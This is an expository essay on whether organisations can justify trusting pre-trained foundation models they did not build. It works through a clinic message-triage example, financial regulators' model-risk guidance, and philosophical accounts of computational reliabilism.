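# Trusting Pre-trained Models That Their Users Did Not Build

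## What changed when teams stopped building their own models

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules. Until the late 2010s, teams that used such a model had commonly trained it themselves. They chose the examples, kept the finished model on their own machines and measured its errors on their own cases. Many teams now start with a large general-purpose model that a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has already trained, and use it over the internet. They can test it as much as they like, but they seldom know what data it was trained on, and often they cannot fix it or stop it from changing. Whether they have good reason to trust its answers is a question for engineers and also for philosophers of science, who were debating a closely related question about computer simulations well before language models became useful.

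### A clinic with two options

A clinic might receive 10,000 messages a month through its patient website, about 200 of them urgent. For example, a patient might mention chest pain halfway through a request for a repeat prescription, or describe a surgical wound that has turned hot and red. The rest are about appointments, refills and test results. Nurses read all the messages in the order they arrive, and the clinic wants software to move the urgent ones up the queue. The software could miss an urgent message or move up an ordinary one, and the first mistake is much worse.

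The clinic also has 20,000 old messages that its nurses have labelled urgent or not urgent. It could train a classifier on them, that is, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A simple classifier attaches a number to every word in its vocabulary, perhaps a high one to "chest" and a negative one to "refill", adds up the numbers for a message, and turns the sum z into a score p between 0 and 1:

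z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x measures how prominent one word is in the message, each w is the number assigned to that word, and b is a constant. The clinic picks a cut-off, and the program flags every message whose p is above it. The w's and b are the model's parameters, or weights, and the model is this formula with the parameters filled in. To find them during training, the computer starts with arbitrary values, scores the labelled messages, compares the scores with the nurses' labels, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. A neural network learns in much the same way, but it stacks many layers of such sums, and its parameters, which can number in the billions, don't correspond to particular words.

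A model can do well on its training messages by learning patterns that happen to hold only in those messages. If one anxious patient wrote a quarter of the urgent messages in the collection, that patient's surname would get a high weight. The team therefore sets aside some labelled messages before training, called the held-out test set. The model never trains on these messages, so its error rate on them is a fair estimate of its error rate on future messages, as long as the future messages resemble them. This test is the core of validation, which means gathering evidence that a model is fit for a stated use. A bespoke model is one that a team trains in this way for one task, on data it chose and with parameters it controls.

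The clinic's other option doesn't require training a model. Someone writes a short instruction, called a prompt, and the clinic's software sends it with each message to a general language model through an API, the interface that passes inputs to a model on the supplier's machines. The model returns either "urgent" or "not urgent." The supplier has trained the model, or at least serves it to others. The clinic is the practitioner, which uses the model and is responsible for the result.

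*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications* (Shifa, Ali and Foulger, 2025) compares the two approaches on real messages from a health system in Illinois. The baseline was a word-weight classifier like the one above, and the researchers tested it against several language models, including GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. Their two-sentence urgency prompt told the model that it was an assistant sorting patients' messages and asked it to answer yes if a message was medically urgent and no otherwise. After further training on the health system's own labelled messages, GPT-4o detected urgency with 97.5% accuracy. However, there were only 280 labelled messages for both training and testing, which is a small sample for such a precise figure and an even weaker basis for judging how the model handles a rare emergency.

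Prompting does not change a model's parameters. The practitioner can put instructions and a few worked examples in the input, and deleting them restores the model's original behavior. The same is true of supplied documents. The clinic's software, for example, might look up its triage protocol or the patient's medication list and paste the relevant passage into the input. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, because it starts from the supplier's trained values and continues training on the practitioner's own examples. If the model runs on the supplier's machines, the practitioner uploads examples and gets access to an altered version, but never receives its parameters. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the practitioner can fine-tune in-house and keep the result unchanged for as long as it likes. In every case, most of what the model can do comes from training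 that the practitioner had no part in.

### How the shift came about

A Stanford group of more than a hundred researchers gave the general models their name. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) defined a foundation model as one that its makers train on broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They thought the existing term "pretrained model" was too narrowly technical to convey how much practice had changed. They chose "foundation" to suggest something unfinished that still carries weight, and added that nobody could yet tell whether this foundation was trustworthy.

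One account dates the start of the pre-trained model era to the end of 2018. These models use self-supervised learning, which takes its training task from raw data, so nobody has to label the data. BERT, an early and influential language model, learned by filling in words missing from sentences. Before 2019, self-supervised learning was one research topic among others in language processing. Afterwards, building on BERT became the normal way to work. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters to its predecessor's 1.5 billion. Users could set it a new task just by describing the task in a prompt, an ability its developers had neither specifically trained for nor foreseen. Teams using BERT had needed labelled examples for fine-tuning, but with GPT-3 they could start without any.

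Teams also stopped specifying tasks so precisely. Ré's *First-Mile vs. Last-Mile AI Systems in the Era of Foundation Models* points out that machine-learning engineers had normally narrowed a task until they could state each step exactly, whereas foundation models moved toward broad, loosely specified tasks. Their makers cannot test for every use in advance because they do not know what all the uses will be, as MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model’s reliability before it’s deployed* explains. Bommasani and colleagues saw a further danger in building so many products on so few models, since any defect in a foundation model passes to everything built on it.

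In 2023 Ré, a computer scientist at Stanford, expected teams to use general models for exploration and drafting, and task-specific models for work that demands very low error rates, since going from 85% to 99% correct means cutting errors by a factor of 15. Two years later, many teams were not dividing the work that way. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents, which are systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, and 14 used models without fine-tuning them. Two teams said the general model already met their needs. Others had found that a fine-tuned model needed costly retraining whenever the supplier released a new version. Teams that build agents are the most likely to use a large language model, and Pan and colleagues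 warn against reading their numbers as estimates of how common each practice is.

Surveys of the financial industry come closer to such an estimate. In the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of the financial firms and 65% of the regulators they surveyed had internal workflows built on external foundation models. But 75% of the firms had also adopted classical machine learning, which includes methods like the clinic's word-weight classifier, so the new models seem to have supplemented the old ones more than replaced them.

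Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate as most important, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The figure comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. It covers all third-party systems, including narrow models that a vendor trained for one purpose, so it is not a count of foundation models. In the same survey, only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. About 100 firms completed the survey, all reporting on their own practices.

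### Opacity from complexity and opacity from secrecy

Philosophers call the problem those firms faced epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know at that time "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". An element is epistemically relevant if it bears on whether the result deserves belief. Humphreys allowed that this can vary from person to person, since one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Because the definition depends on both the agent and the time, a model can be opaque to the clinic but less so to its maker, and it can become less opaque over time. Humphreys used a stronger term, essential opacity, for cases in which X's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys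 was writing about computer simulations, which run through more steps, and faster, than any person or group could follow.

Complexity of that sort affects everybody. The engineers who trained a large language model can print out every parameter and still be unable to trace how billions of them together produced the word "urgent". Secrecy affects only outsiders, such as a clinic that does not know which documents the supplier trained the model on. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) distinguishes between opacity that arises from the computation itself and opacity that arises from restricted access. Its example of the latter is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS is not too complex to follow. In Humphreys's terms, complexity comes close to making a model essentially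 opaque to human beings, but secrecy does not, because the supplier could end it by publishing.

The clinic's word-weight classifier is neither secret nor too complex to understand, because a nurse with enough time could read through the list of weights. If the clinic had trained a deep neural network on its 20,000 messages instead, nothing about the model would have been hidden from the clinic, but nobody could have followed how it worked. Many models that teams built themselves were like that, so teams often didn't understand their models even before they switched to pre-trained ones. They did know their data and control the parameters. A team that gets its model from a supplier usually loses that knowledge of the data, and often loses control of the parameters too.

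Researchers can partly measure how much suppliers withhold. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models are like and how people use them. The average was about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the team had revised its questions and added companies. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Developers that release their models' parameters do not necessarily disclose much else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30, while IBM, which also releases its models openly, scored 95.

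### Relying, trusting and having grounds for either

A clinic relies on a model when it arranges its work so that the outcome depends on the model's output. Trust is an attitude, roughly a readiness to accept the output without checking each time because one expects it to be right. Either can occur without the other. A clinic short of night staff may rely on a classifier that nobody there trusts, and a nurse may trust a classifier that has no influence on the order of the queue.

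Reliance and trust also need different justifications. Reliance is an action, so whether it is justified depends on how serious mistakes would be, what the alternatives are and what safeguards are in place. The clinic may reasonably let a mediocre classifier order the queue if nurses still read every message on the day it arrives. Trust depends on the belief that the model is reliable, meaning that it tends to give correct results in this kind of case, and that belief needs evidence.

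Suppose the clinic chose its model because of an advertisement and happened to choose a good one. Most of what the nurses came to believe through it would be true, but the clinic would have no answer for a family that asked why it had trusted the software. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) hold that a responsible user needs both a reliable process and reasons to think it reliable. They find the same requirement in computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify belief in a computer's output without transparency. They argue that how reliable the process must be depends on the moral stakes of the particular use.

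Reasons for trusting a model also help only the people who know them. Schmidt and Blatt describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A newcomer may take the label as certain and judge unreliably, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious and judges reliably. Likewise, the supplier's engineers may have excellent reasons to trust their language model with medical text, but a triage nurse doesn't have those reasons until somebody passes them on in a usable form. Schmidt and Blatt think that most users will have to get their reasons from certification, which an independent body could provide. The 81% of British financial firms that rely on their suppliers' assurances get their reasons from a party with an interest in the sale.

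## How a model the team controls is validated, and what is lost with a received one

Banks were using statistical models to price loans and predict losses long before language models existed, and their supervisors have written detailed guidance on how to check one. The current American guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to replace guidance from 2011. A clinic doesn't have to follow bank guidance, but the way this guidance divides the work of checking a model suits the clinic's classifier well.

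The agencies split validation into three parts. A review of conceptual soundness checks whether the model's design suits its purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model keeps performing as expected when conditions change.

### Checking the clinic's own classifier

A reviewer of conceptual soundness starts with the choices behind the model, including the selection of data. For the clinic, the reviewer asks where the 20,000 old messages came from and who labelled them. If every message came from adult patients, the classifier has seen no examples of how parents describe a sick baby. If two nurses disagreed about whether a mild fever after surgery is urgent, their labels conflict, and training will produce a compromise between them.

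The formula deserves the same scrutiny. The classifier adds up words regardless of their order, so "chest pain, no fever" and "fever, no chest pain" get the same score. A reviewer can see this weakness before running any tests and decide whether it matters for a tool that only reorders a queue.

The cut-off is a design choice too, and the clinic can derive it from its own priorities. Suppose it judges one missed urgent message to be as bad as 20 false alarms. If a message has probability p of being urgent, leaving it in place has an expected cost of 20p, and moving it up has an expected cost of 1 − p. Moving it up is better when

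20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21, or about 0.048.

The calculation treats the classifier's scores as probabilities, so about one in 20 messages scored 0.05 should be urgent. The reviewer can check this against the labelled messages and correct the scores if they are too high or too low.

Outcomes analysis begins with the held-out test set. Suppose the results imply that in an ordinary month, with 200 urgent messages among 10,000, the classifier would catch 184 of the urgent ones and wrongly move up 900 of the others. It would be right about 9,084 messages, or about 91%. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 98%. But the clinic counts a missed urgent message as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the classifier's mistakes add up to 16 × 20 + 900 = 1,220 units a month and the other program's to 200 × 20 = 4,000. If the clinic had compared only accuracy, it would have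 chosen the program that flags nothing, which is why the agencies want performance judged against the model's objectives and business use.

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies also want a model's outputs compared with real-world outcomes, and a nurse's label is only a judgement about an outcome. The clinic could look up whether patients whose messages the nurses had labelled "not urgent" went to an emergency department within two days. The agencies recommend this kind of check when a model's design depends heavily on expert judgement, because outcome data also help to evaluate that judgement. They list out-of-time testing among the tests for the development stage. The clinic would, for example, train on messages up to June and test on messages from July onwards, which is closer to how it will use the classifier than a random split of the archive.

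Monitoring continues after launch. Suppose the clinic opens a maternity service and patients start to write that their baby is moving less than usual. Few old messages use those words in that sense, so the classifier gives them little weight and leaves the messages where they are. The nurses still read every message, so the monthly count of missed urgent messages rises and somebody notices.

The agencies name several remedies for a model that no longer performs well. One is an overlay, a correction applied to the model's output, such as a rule that moves up any message containing "baby" and "moving less". Another is to redevelop the model. The team searches its training data and finds only two messages about fetal movement, one of them with the wrong label. It corrects the label, adds 80 newly labelled messages, retrains the model, and reruns the test set to check that nothing else has got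 worse. If something has, the team can go back to the old parameters, which it still has on file.

### Running the same checks on a general model

If the clinic replaces its classifier with a general language model behind an API, it can review the conceptual soundness of only the parts it designed itself. It can document why it chose the model and which instructions and worked examples it put in the prompt. It cannot examine the selection of training data or the assumptions behind the training, and nobody made those choices with triage in mind. A reviewer also has no formula from which to predict a weakness like the indifference to word order.

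The cut-off is also harder to set. If a model answers only "urgent" or "not urgent", the clinic doesn't know what cut-off separates the two. The clinic can add "if in doubt, answer urgent" to the prompt, or ask for a score from 0 to 100, but only testing will show how the answers change and whether the scores can be treated as probabilities.

The agencies accept that reviewers cannot always evaluate a model's theory. For some models they suggest measures of interpretability, meaning how well people can understand what drives the output, or benchmarking against other models. The clinic can benchmark with little effort by running its old classifier alongside the general model and having a nurse read the messages on which they disagree. This will reveal errors in each model but not the errors they share, and it won't explain why the general model went wrong.

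The clinic can still do almost all of outcomes analysis with a received model, and one part gets easier. It no longer needs its labelled messages for training, so it can use nearly all of them for testing. If 2% of the archive is urgent, that means about 400 urgent test cases, compared with 100 if the clinic had set aside a quarter of its messages. The clinic does need to keep the messages it uses while writing the prompt out of the test set, because rewriting a prompt until it handles 50 particular messages fits it to those messages.

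The clinic loses the guarantee that the model has never seen the test cases. Private patient messages are unlikely to have been in a supplier's training data, unless the clinic had already sent them to a supplier that trains on its customers' inputs. Published test questions are much more likely to have been included.

A test score is also harder to interpret without a review of the design. The clinic could see that its own training data held hardly any maternity messages, so it knew that a good score was weak evidence of how well the classifier handled them. It does not know what gaps the general model's training data has. The general model may well handle pregnancy better than the old classifier did, because text about pregnancy is plentiful. But it may also fail on something the clinic has no reason to suspect, such as the local name of a walk-in centre, and a test set made from old messages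 will reveal that only if some of them mention it.

The clinic also keeps its monthly count of missed messages, but a rise in that count now has more possible causes. The old classifier was a file that nobody had altered, so any change in its results had to come from the patients or the labelling. With the general model, the supplier may also have altered the model without notice.

Repair differs most between a model the team controls and one it receives. When the general model misses messages about fetal movement, the clinic can add a sentence to the prompt, add an overlay, or try another supplier's model. Adding a sentence takes five minutes, much less time than labelling 80 messages. But the clinic cannot find out what in the training data caused the failure, so it cannot tell whether it has fixed an isolated gap or one symptom of a wider problem. The new sentence can also affect unrelated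 messages, for instance by making the model treat every mention of a baby as urgent, so the clinic has to rerun the whole test.

### What each level of access allows

These losses depend on how the supplier provides the model to the clinic. Only some APIs allow fine-tuning. Suppliers that release a model's parameters usually keep its training data private, although some publish both, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo language models.

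| Check | API only | API with fine-tuning | Open weights | Open weights and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the clinic's own labelled messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor results in use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm that training data did not include the test messages | No | Only for the clinic's own fine-tuning examples | Only for the clinic's own fine-tuning examples | Yes, by searching the data |
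| Review design choices | Prompt only | Prompt and fine-tuning examples | Also the model's architecture | Also the supplier's selection of data |
| Study the model's internal workings | No | No | Yes, with specialist methods | Yes, with specialist methods |
| Trace an error to training examples | No | Own examples only | Own examples only | Partly, at high cost |
| Repair by further training | No | Yes, within the supplier's limits | Yes | Yes |
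| Keep one version unchanged | Only while the supplier offers it | Only while the supplier offers it | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows, which directly concern whether the model gives correct answers, are the same at every level. Open weights help most with version control. They help less with the clinic's understanding of the model, because the model is still as complex as before.

A small team can do less with access to the data than the table suggests. A search finds exact copies of a test message more easily than paraphrases, and tracing one wrong answer back through trillions of words is a research project. A clinic could not afford to retrain such a model from scratch. Outsiders with more resources can use the published data to do this work and report what they find.

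### What bank supervisors expect of buyers

Banks have long bought models as well as built them, and the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies devote the last part of SR 26-2 to vendor products. They acknowledge that a vendor may withhold the code, data and methodology that a bank would have for its own model, but write that "the principles of model risk management remain applicable." They say sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, then monitoring the model and analysing its outcomes. They don't explain how a bank can understand development data that the vendor withholds.

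The guidance is also limited in force and scope. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 therefore covers the kind of model that the clinic's word-weight classifier is, but not a language model that reads messages and writes an answer.

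In its bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a public request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They had apparently not issued it by early December 2026. Supervisors had meanwhile begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

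The OCC has since filled part of the gap on its own. On 4 November it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, including ordinary chatbots. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 leaves them out. Its sixteen components include extensions to model risk management, third-party risk and performance monitoring.

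In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's controls could grow stricter as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based program with authority to start payments may present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. On that principle, whether nurses still read the messages at the bottom of the queue should matter more to the clinic than whether it uses a word-weight classifier or a language model. However, Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

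American policy on suppliers is also loosening. A second client alert, Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), describes new guidance on third parties that the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed in September 2026. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other factors make up for information that a financial technology company is not permitted to share. The bank would remain liable for the company's actions in performing regulated banking activities. The proposal is also non-binding, and the comment period closed on 16 November.

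India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), issued stricter guidance on 3 December 2026 for banks and other financial firms, explicitly covering AI and models from outside providers. Firms should have an outside provider's model independently validated even if the provider has already supplied validation, certification or another assurance, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). Most of the British financial firms in the Bank of England's survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances, so they would not meet this standard.

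On 24 June, the RBI released a draft for comment, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), which sets out the reasoning in more detail, though some of its wording may have changed by December. The draft defines a model far more broadly than the American agencies do. It includes foundation models, and also a spreadsheet that calculates loan prices if a bank bases its rates on it. SR 26-2 excludes both generative AI and simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

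The draft also says a bank should negotiate a contract that gives it enough technical documentation to validate the model, along with audit rights for itself and its supervisor. If the provider still does not disclose enough about an AI model, the bank should identify the risks this creates and reduce them, for example by limiting how it uses the model. Where nobody can fully explain a model's outputs, the RBI wants more testing, and ways to corroborate the outputs before anyone acts on them.

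A small rural co-operative bank has little chance of winning audit rights from one of the world's largest AI companies. The advice on limiting use probably matters more to such a bank than the advice on contracts, because the bank can limit its use of the model without the supplier's help. The same is true of the clinic, which can decide that the model may move messages up the queue but never close one.

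In its draft, the RBI wants a documented impact assessment before any change to a model, and a material change should restart validation and approval. A bank can do this for a model it updates itself. If the supplier makes the update, the bank can assess it beforehand only if the supplier gives notice. The draft lists changes in a model's behaviour after provider updates among the risks a bank should consider, but does not require providers to announce updates.

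### What suppliers have to disclose

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, so that those companies can understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the type and origin of the training data and the methods used to curate it. The requirement has applied since August 2025, but suppliers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

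A European clinic could ask for this documentation if it built its own triage software on such a model, but not if it bought finished software, because the model's supplier must provide it to whoever builds the system. Suppliers may protect their trade secrets, and they have to give more detailed information on training and design choices only to the authorities, on request. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the law classes them as posing a systemic risk.

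Every supplier must also publish a summary of its training content. In the European Commission's template for this summary, suppliers list the internet domains from which they collected the most content, generally the top 10% by volume. The clinic could learn from this list that a supplier had used a large medical website, but not whether the training data included a particular set of test questions. The summary therefore does not restore the guarantee that the test cases are new to the model.

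Suppliers don't voluntarily disclose enough to fill these gaps. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers also disclosed little about the computing power used in training and about the use and effects of models after release. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 points out of 100 each. For validation, the missing information about use after release may matter most. A supplier can see complaints from thousands of customers, and a clinic about to use the model for triage would learn a lot from a list of the failures that other hospitals have already reported.

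### Control without understanding

Training its own model gives a team less assurance than the comparison so far suggests. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained models several times on the same data with the same method. They changed only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting values of the parameters. The resulting models did about equally well on held-out test data but differed, sometimes widely, on cases unlike the training data.

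One of their examples was software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Models that differed only in their random seed performed almost identically on images from the kinds of camera in the training data, but their performance varied much more on images from a kind of camera absent from that data. The researchers called a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data, because nothing in the procedure favours the ones that will work elsewhere.

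The clinic's classifier can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the words "surgical" and "wound" always occur together in the 20,000 messages, and each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. Then only the sum of the two weights affects any score. Training changes each weight in proportion to its x, so it moves both by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its arbitrary starting value.

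Suppose b = −1 and the weights for "surgical" and "wound" must sum to 4 to fit the data. If both weights start at 0, they end at 2 and 2. If "surgical" starts at 3 and "wound" at −1, they end at 4 and 0. With no other informative words, a message containing both words gets z = 3 and p = 0.95 from either version, so the test set doesn't reveal the difference. When a patient writes "my wound has opened", the first version gives p = 0.73 and the second gives p = 0.27, so with a cut-off of 0.5, only the first would move the message up the queue.

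A nurse who read the list of weights would notice that "wound" had no effect. This check is possible because the classifier is simple, and a team that controlled a deep neural network could not rely on it. The Google researchers had their data, their code and every parameter, and still needed extra tests to find which of their models would fail on a new camera. They recommended stress tests, which are sets of cases that test for a particular weakness that matters for the intended use. The clinic could write 50 messages that mention a wound without the word "surgical" and run them through either of its two options, because the test does not require access to parameters.

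The general model would probably pass that test, because its training data included the word "wound" in many other settings. But the supplier's training could also have produced many other models, and two general models with the same score on a public benchmark can still handle the clinic's messages differently.

One advantage of a popular model is that more people examine it than any clinic could assign to test its own. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies look for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. At a small clinic, the person who tests the classifier may well be the person who built it. Outside researchers, competitors and many dissatisfied users examine a widely used language model. They are independent and often have expertise, but they have no power to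 make the supplier change anything.

Their findings also apply only partly to a team's own use, because most concern other tasks and some concern versions that the supplier has since replaced. A clinic that reads about a model's strong results on medical licensing questions learns something about the model's medical knowledge but little about how it handles a rambling message that mentions chest pain in the last line. Results from other clinics with similar patients would be far more useful, if the clinics shared them. Morrison Foerster reports that the third-party guidance American regulators proposed in September would let banks join a consortium to work on supplier risk together, which could include sharing their test results.

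Wide use also spreads a model's defects, as Bommasani and colleagues warned, and a single clinic's tests will not show this. For a similar reason, SR 26-2 advises banks to consider model risk both individually and across all their models. If 100 clinics each train their own classifier, another clinic's classifier will often catch a badly worded complaint that one misses. But if they all send their messages to the same general model with similar prompts, that complaint is likely to wait at the bottom of every queue.

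## Whether a model can be relied on without being understood

A clinic that uses a general model through an API can count the model's mistakes but cannot find out how it works. People are in much the same position with their own eyesight. Someone who sees that a door is closed has good grounds for believing it, although few people could explain how the brain recognizes a closed door from light on the retina. The philosopher Alvin Goldman used cases like this to develop process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process.

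### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. In their formula, S is a person, p is a statement about a simulation's results, t is a time and m is a reliable simulation:

If S believes p at t as a result of m, then S is justified in believing p at t.

For the clinic, S might be a nurse, p the statement that a certain message is urgent, and m the language model, provided it is reliable. The nurse does not have to follow the computation. Nobody could follow most simulations, so Durán and Formanek look for evidence of reliability outside the computation. They use Goldman's example of an espresso machine to show why reliability matters. If a reliable machine makes a good cup of coffee, the next cup is likely to be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable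 machine was luck.

Goldman's original theory is awkward as practical advice, because under it a nurse could be justified in believing a model without having any idea that it was reliable. Internalists object that justification depends on reasons the believer can bring to mind. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) sides with them, arguing that reflective knowledge, unlike mere reliability, explains how human knowledge accumulates.

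Durán and Formanek concede part of the point. The nurse may rely on the model without tracing its steps, but anyone who calls it reliable has to give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must also be reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of methods ends.

### What an outside user can learn from the four sources

The reasons can come from four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

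In simulation research, verification means checking that a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation means comparing its results with measurements of the real system. The clinic can validate a language model on its own labelled messages. But there are no equations for urgency that the model is meant to solve, so verification covers little beyond the supplier's software. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert knowledge because these methods draw on mathematics, but the clinic has to do without verification, which is the mathematical part.

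In robustness analysis, researchers run several models built on different assumptions, look for a result that all of them share, and work out which common feature produces it. One group compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One simulation followed individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the map into cells and moved people between them. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both. It infected a larger share of the population in the simulation with cells, by 5% to 10%, which the researchers explained by that simulation's assumption that people mix evenly.

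The clinic could send its messages to models from three suppliers and see where they agree. However, the suppliers probably trained them on much of the same public text, so agreement may reflect a shared mistake. Unlike the epidemic researchers, the clinic also could not trace a disagreement to a difference in design.

The history of uses covers the techniques behind a program as well as the program itself. Engineers keep methods that have worked and drop those that have failed. Durán, in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. An outside user can easily read about a language model's successes, but suppliers publish little about how their models fail after release.

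Specialists use expert knowledge to choose a simulation's assumptions and to judge whether its results fall within the expected range. Durán and Formanek call this knowledge a rather weak source on its own, since experts can be idiosyncratic. The clinic's nurses can judge the model's answers, but they had no say in its training, and the engineers who trained it may know nothing about triage.

### From simulations to machine learning

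Unlike most simulations, machine-learning models usually don't start from a theory of what they model. Durán therefore replaced the four sources with a broader set of "reliability indicators" when extending computational reliabilism to machine learning. These fall into three groups. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy, error rates and tolerance of new kinds of data. The second, scientific practice, concerns whether the design draws on established theories, concepts and expertise. The third is social and covers what happens when other people debate, test and try to replicate the outputs.

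Durán uses a notorious case to show why good performance does not make a model reliable. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because it has no connection to any account of crime in criminology, psychology or law.

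Scrutiny by others can correct a system with much better scientific foundations. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for drug candidates, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the team that proposed it accepted limits on its use. Durán considers that exchange part of what made the system reliable.

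A model with a good record in one place may also do poorly in another. IBM sold its cancer advice system, Watson for Oncology, to hospitals in several countries. Durán reports that despite its success in the United States, only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched the local doctors' best judgement. A rural clinic should therefore be careful about relying on a model's results from a city hospital.

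Durán does not say how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. Two reviewers could accept the whole theory, look at the same evidence about the clinic's model, and disagree about whether the nurses may believe it.

### Duede's argument by elimination

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what justifies scientists in relying on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The argument works by elimination:

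1. The justification could be past success alone, or the kind of justification people have for relying on an instrument, or the kind they have for relying on an expert, or something new.
2. Past success alone is not enough, because nobody knows the limits within which the model will go on succeeding.
3. Reliance on an instrument requires a physical process that connects it to the world, or known principles, and a deep learning model has neither.
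4. Reliance on an expert requires reasons that somebody can examine, and nobody can examine a model's reasons.
5. Scientists are nevertheless sometimes justified in relying on deep learning models.
6. Their justification is therefore of a new kind.

Duede argues that deep learning's general record of success doesn't help show whether a particular model is reliable, because nobody has counted the failed attempts, and one model's failure is little evidence about another. A model's own record is a better guide, but only for cases like those it was tested on. Models with equal test scores can behave differently in use, and in many fields unusual cases are too varied for any test set to cover.

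*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) uses dragonflies to show that a reliable process can still produce false beliefs. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light, which works well at ponds. But oil polarises light even more strongly, so they land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Suppose the clinic receives 50 rare kinds of emergency, each accounting for one in 500 urgent messages, so that together they make up a tenth of the total. A test set with 400 urgent messages has about a 45% chance (0.998⁴⁰⁰) of containing no example of a given kind, so it will probably leave out about 22 of the 50 kinds. But it still gives a fair estimate of the overall share of urgent messages that the model misses, because the rare emergencies as a group are about as common in the test as in the clinic's queue.

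Past success can therefore justify a belief about the model's average performance, as long as next year's messages resemble last year's. It can't justify a belief about how well the model handles messages on fetal movement if the test contained none. Duede's premise is too strong for a clinic that needs only the average, though it is right for a nurse who has to decide about one unusual message.

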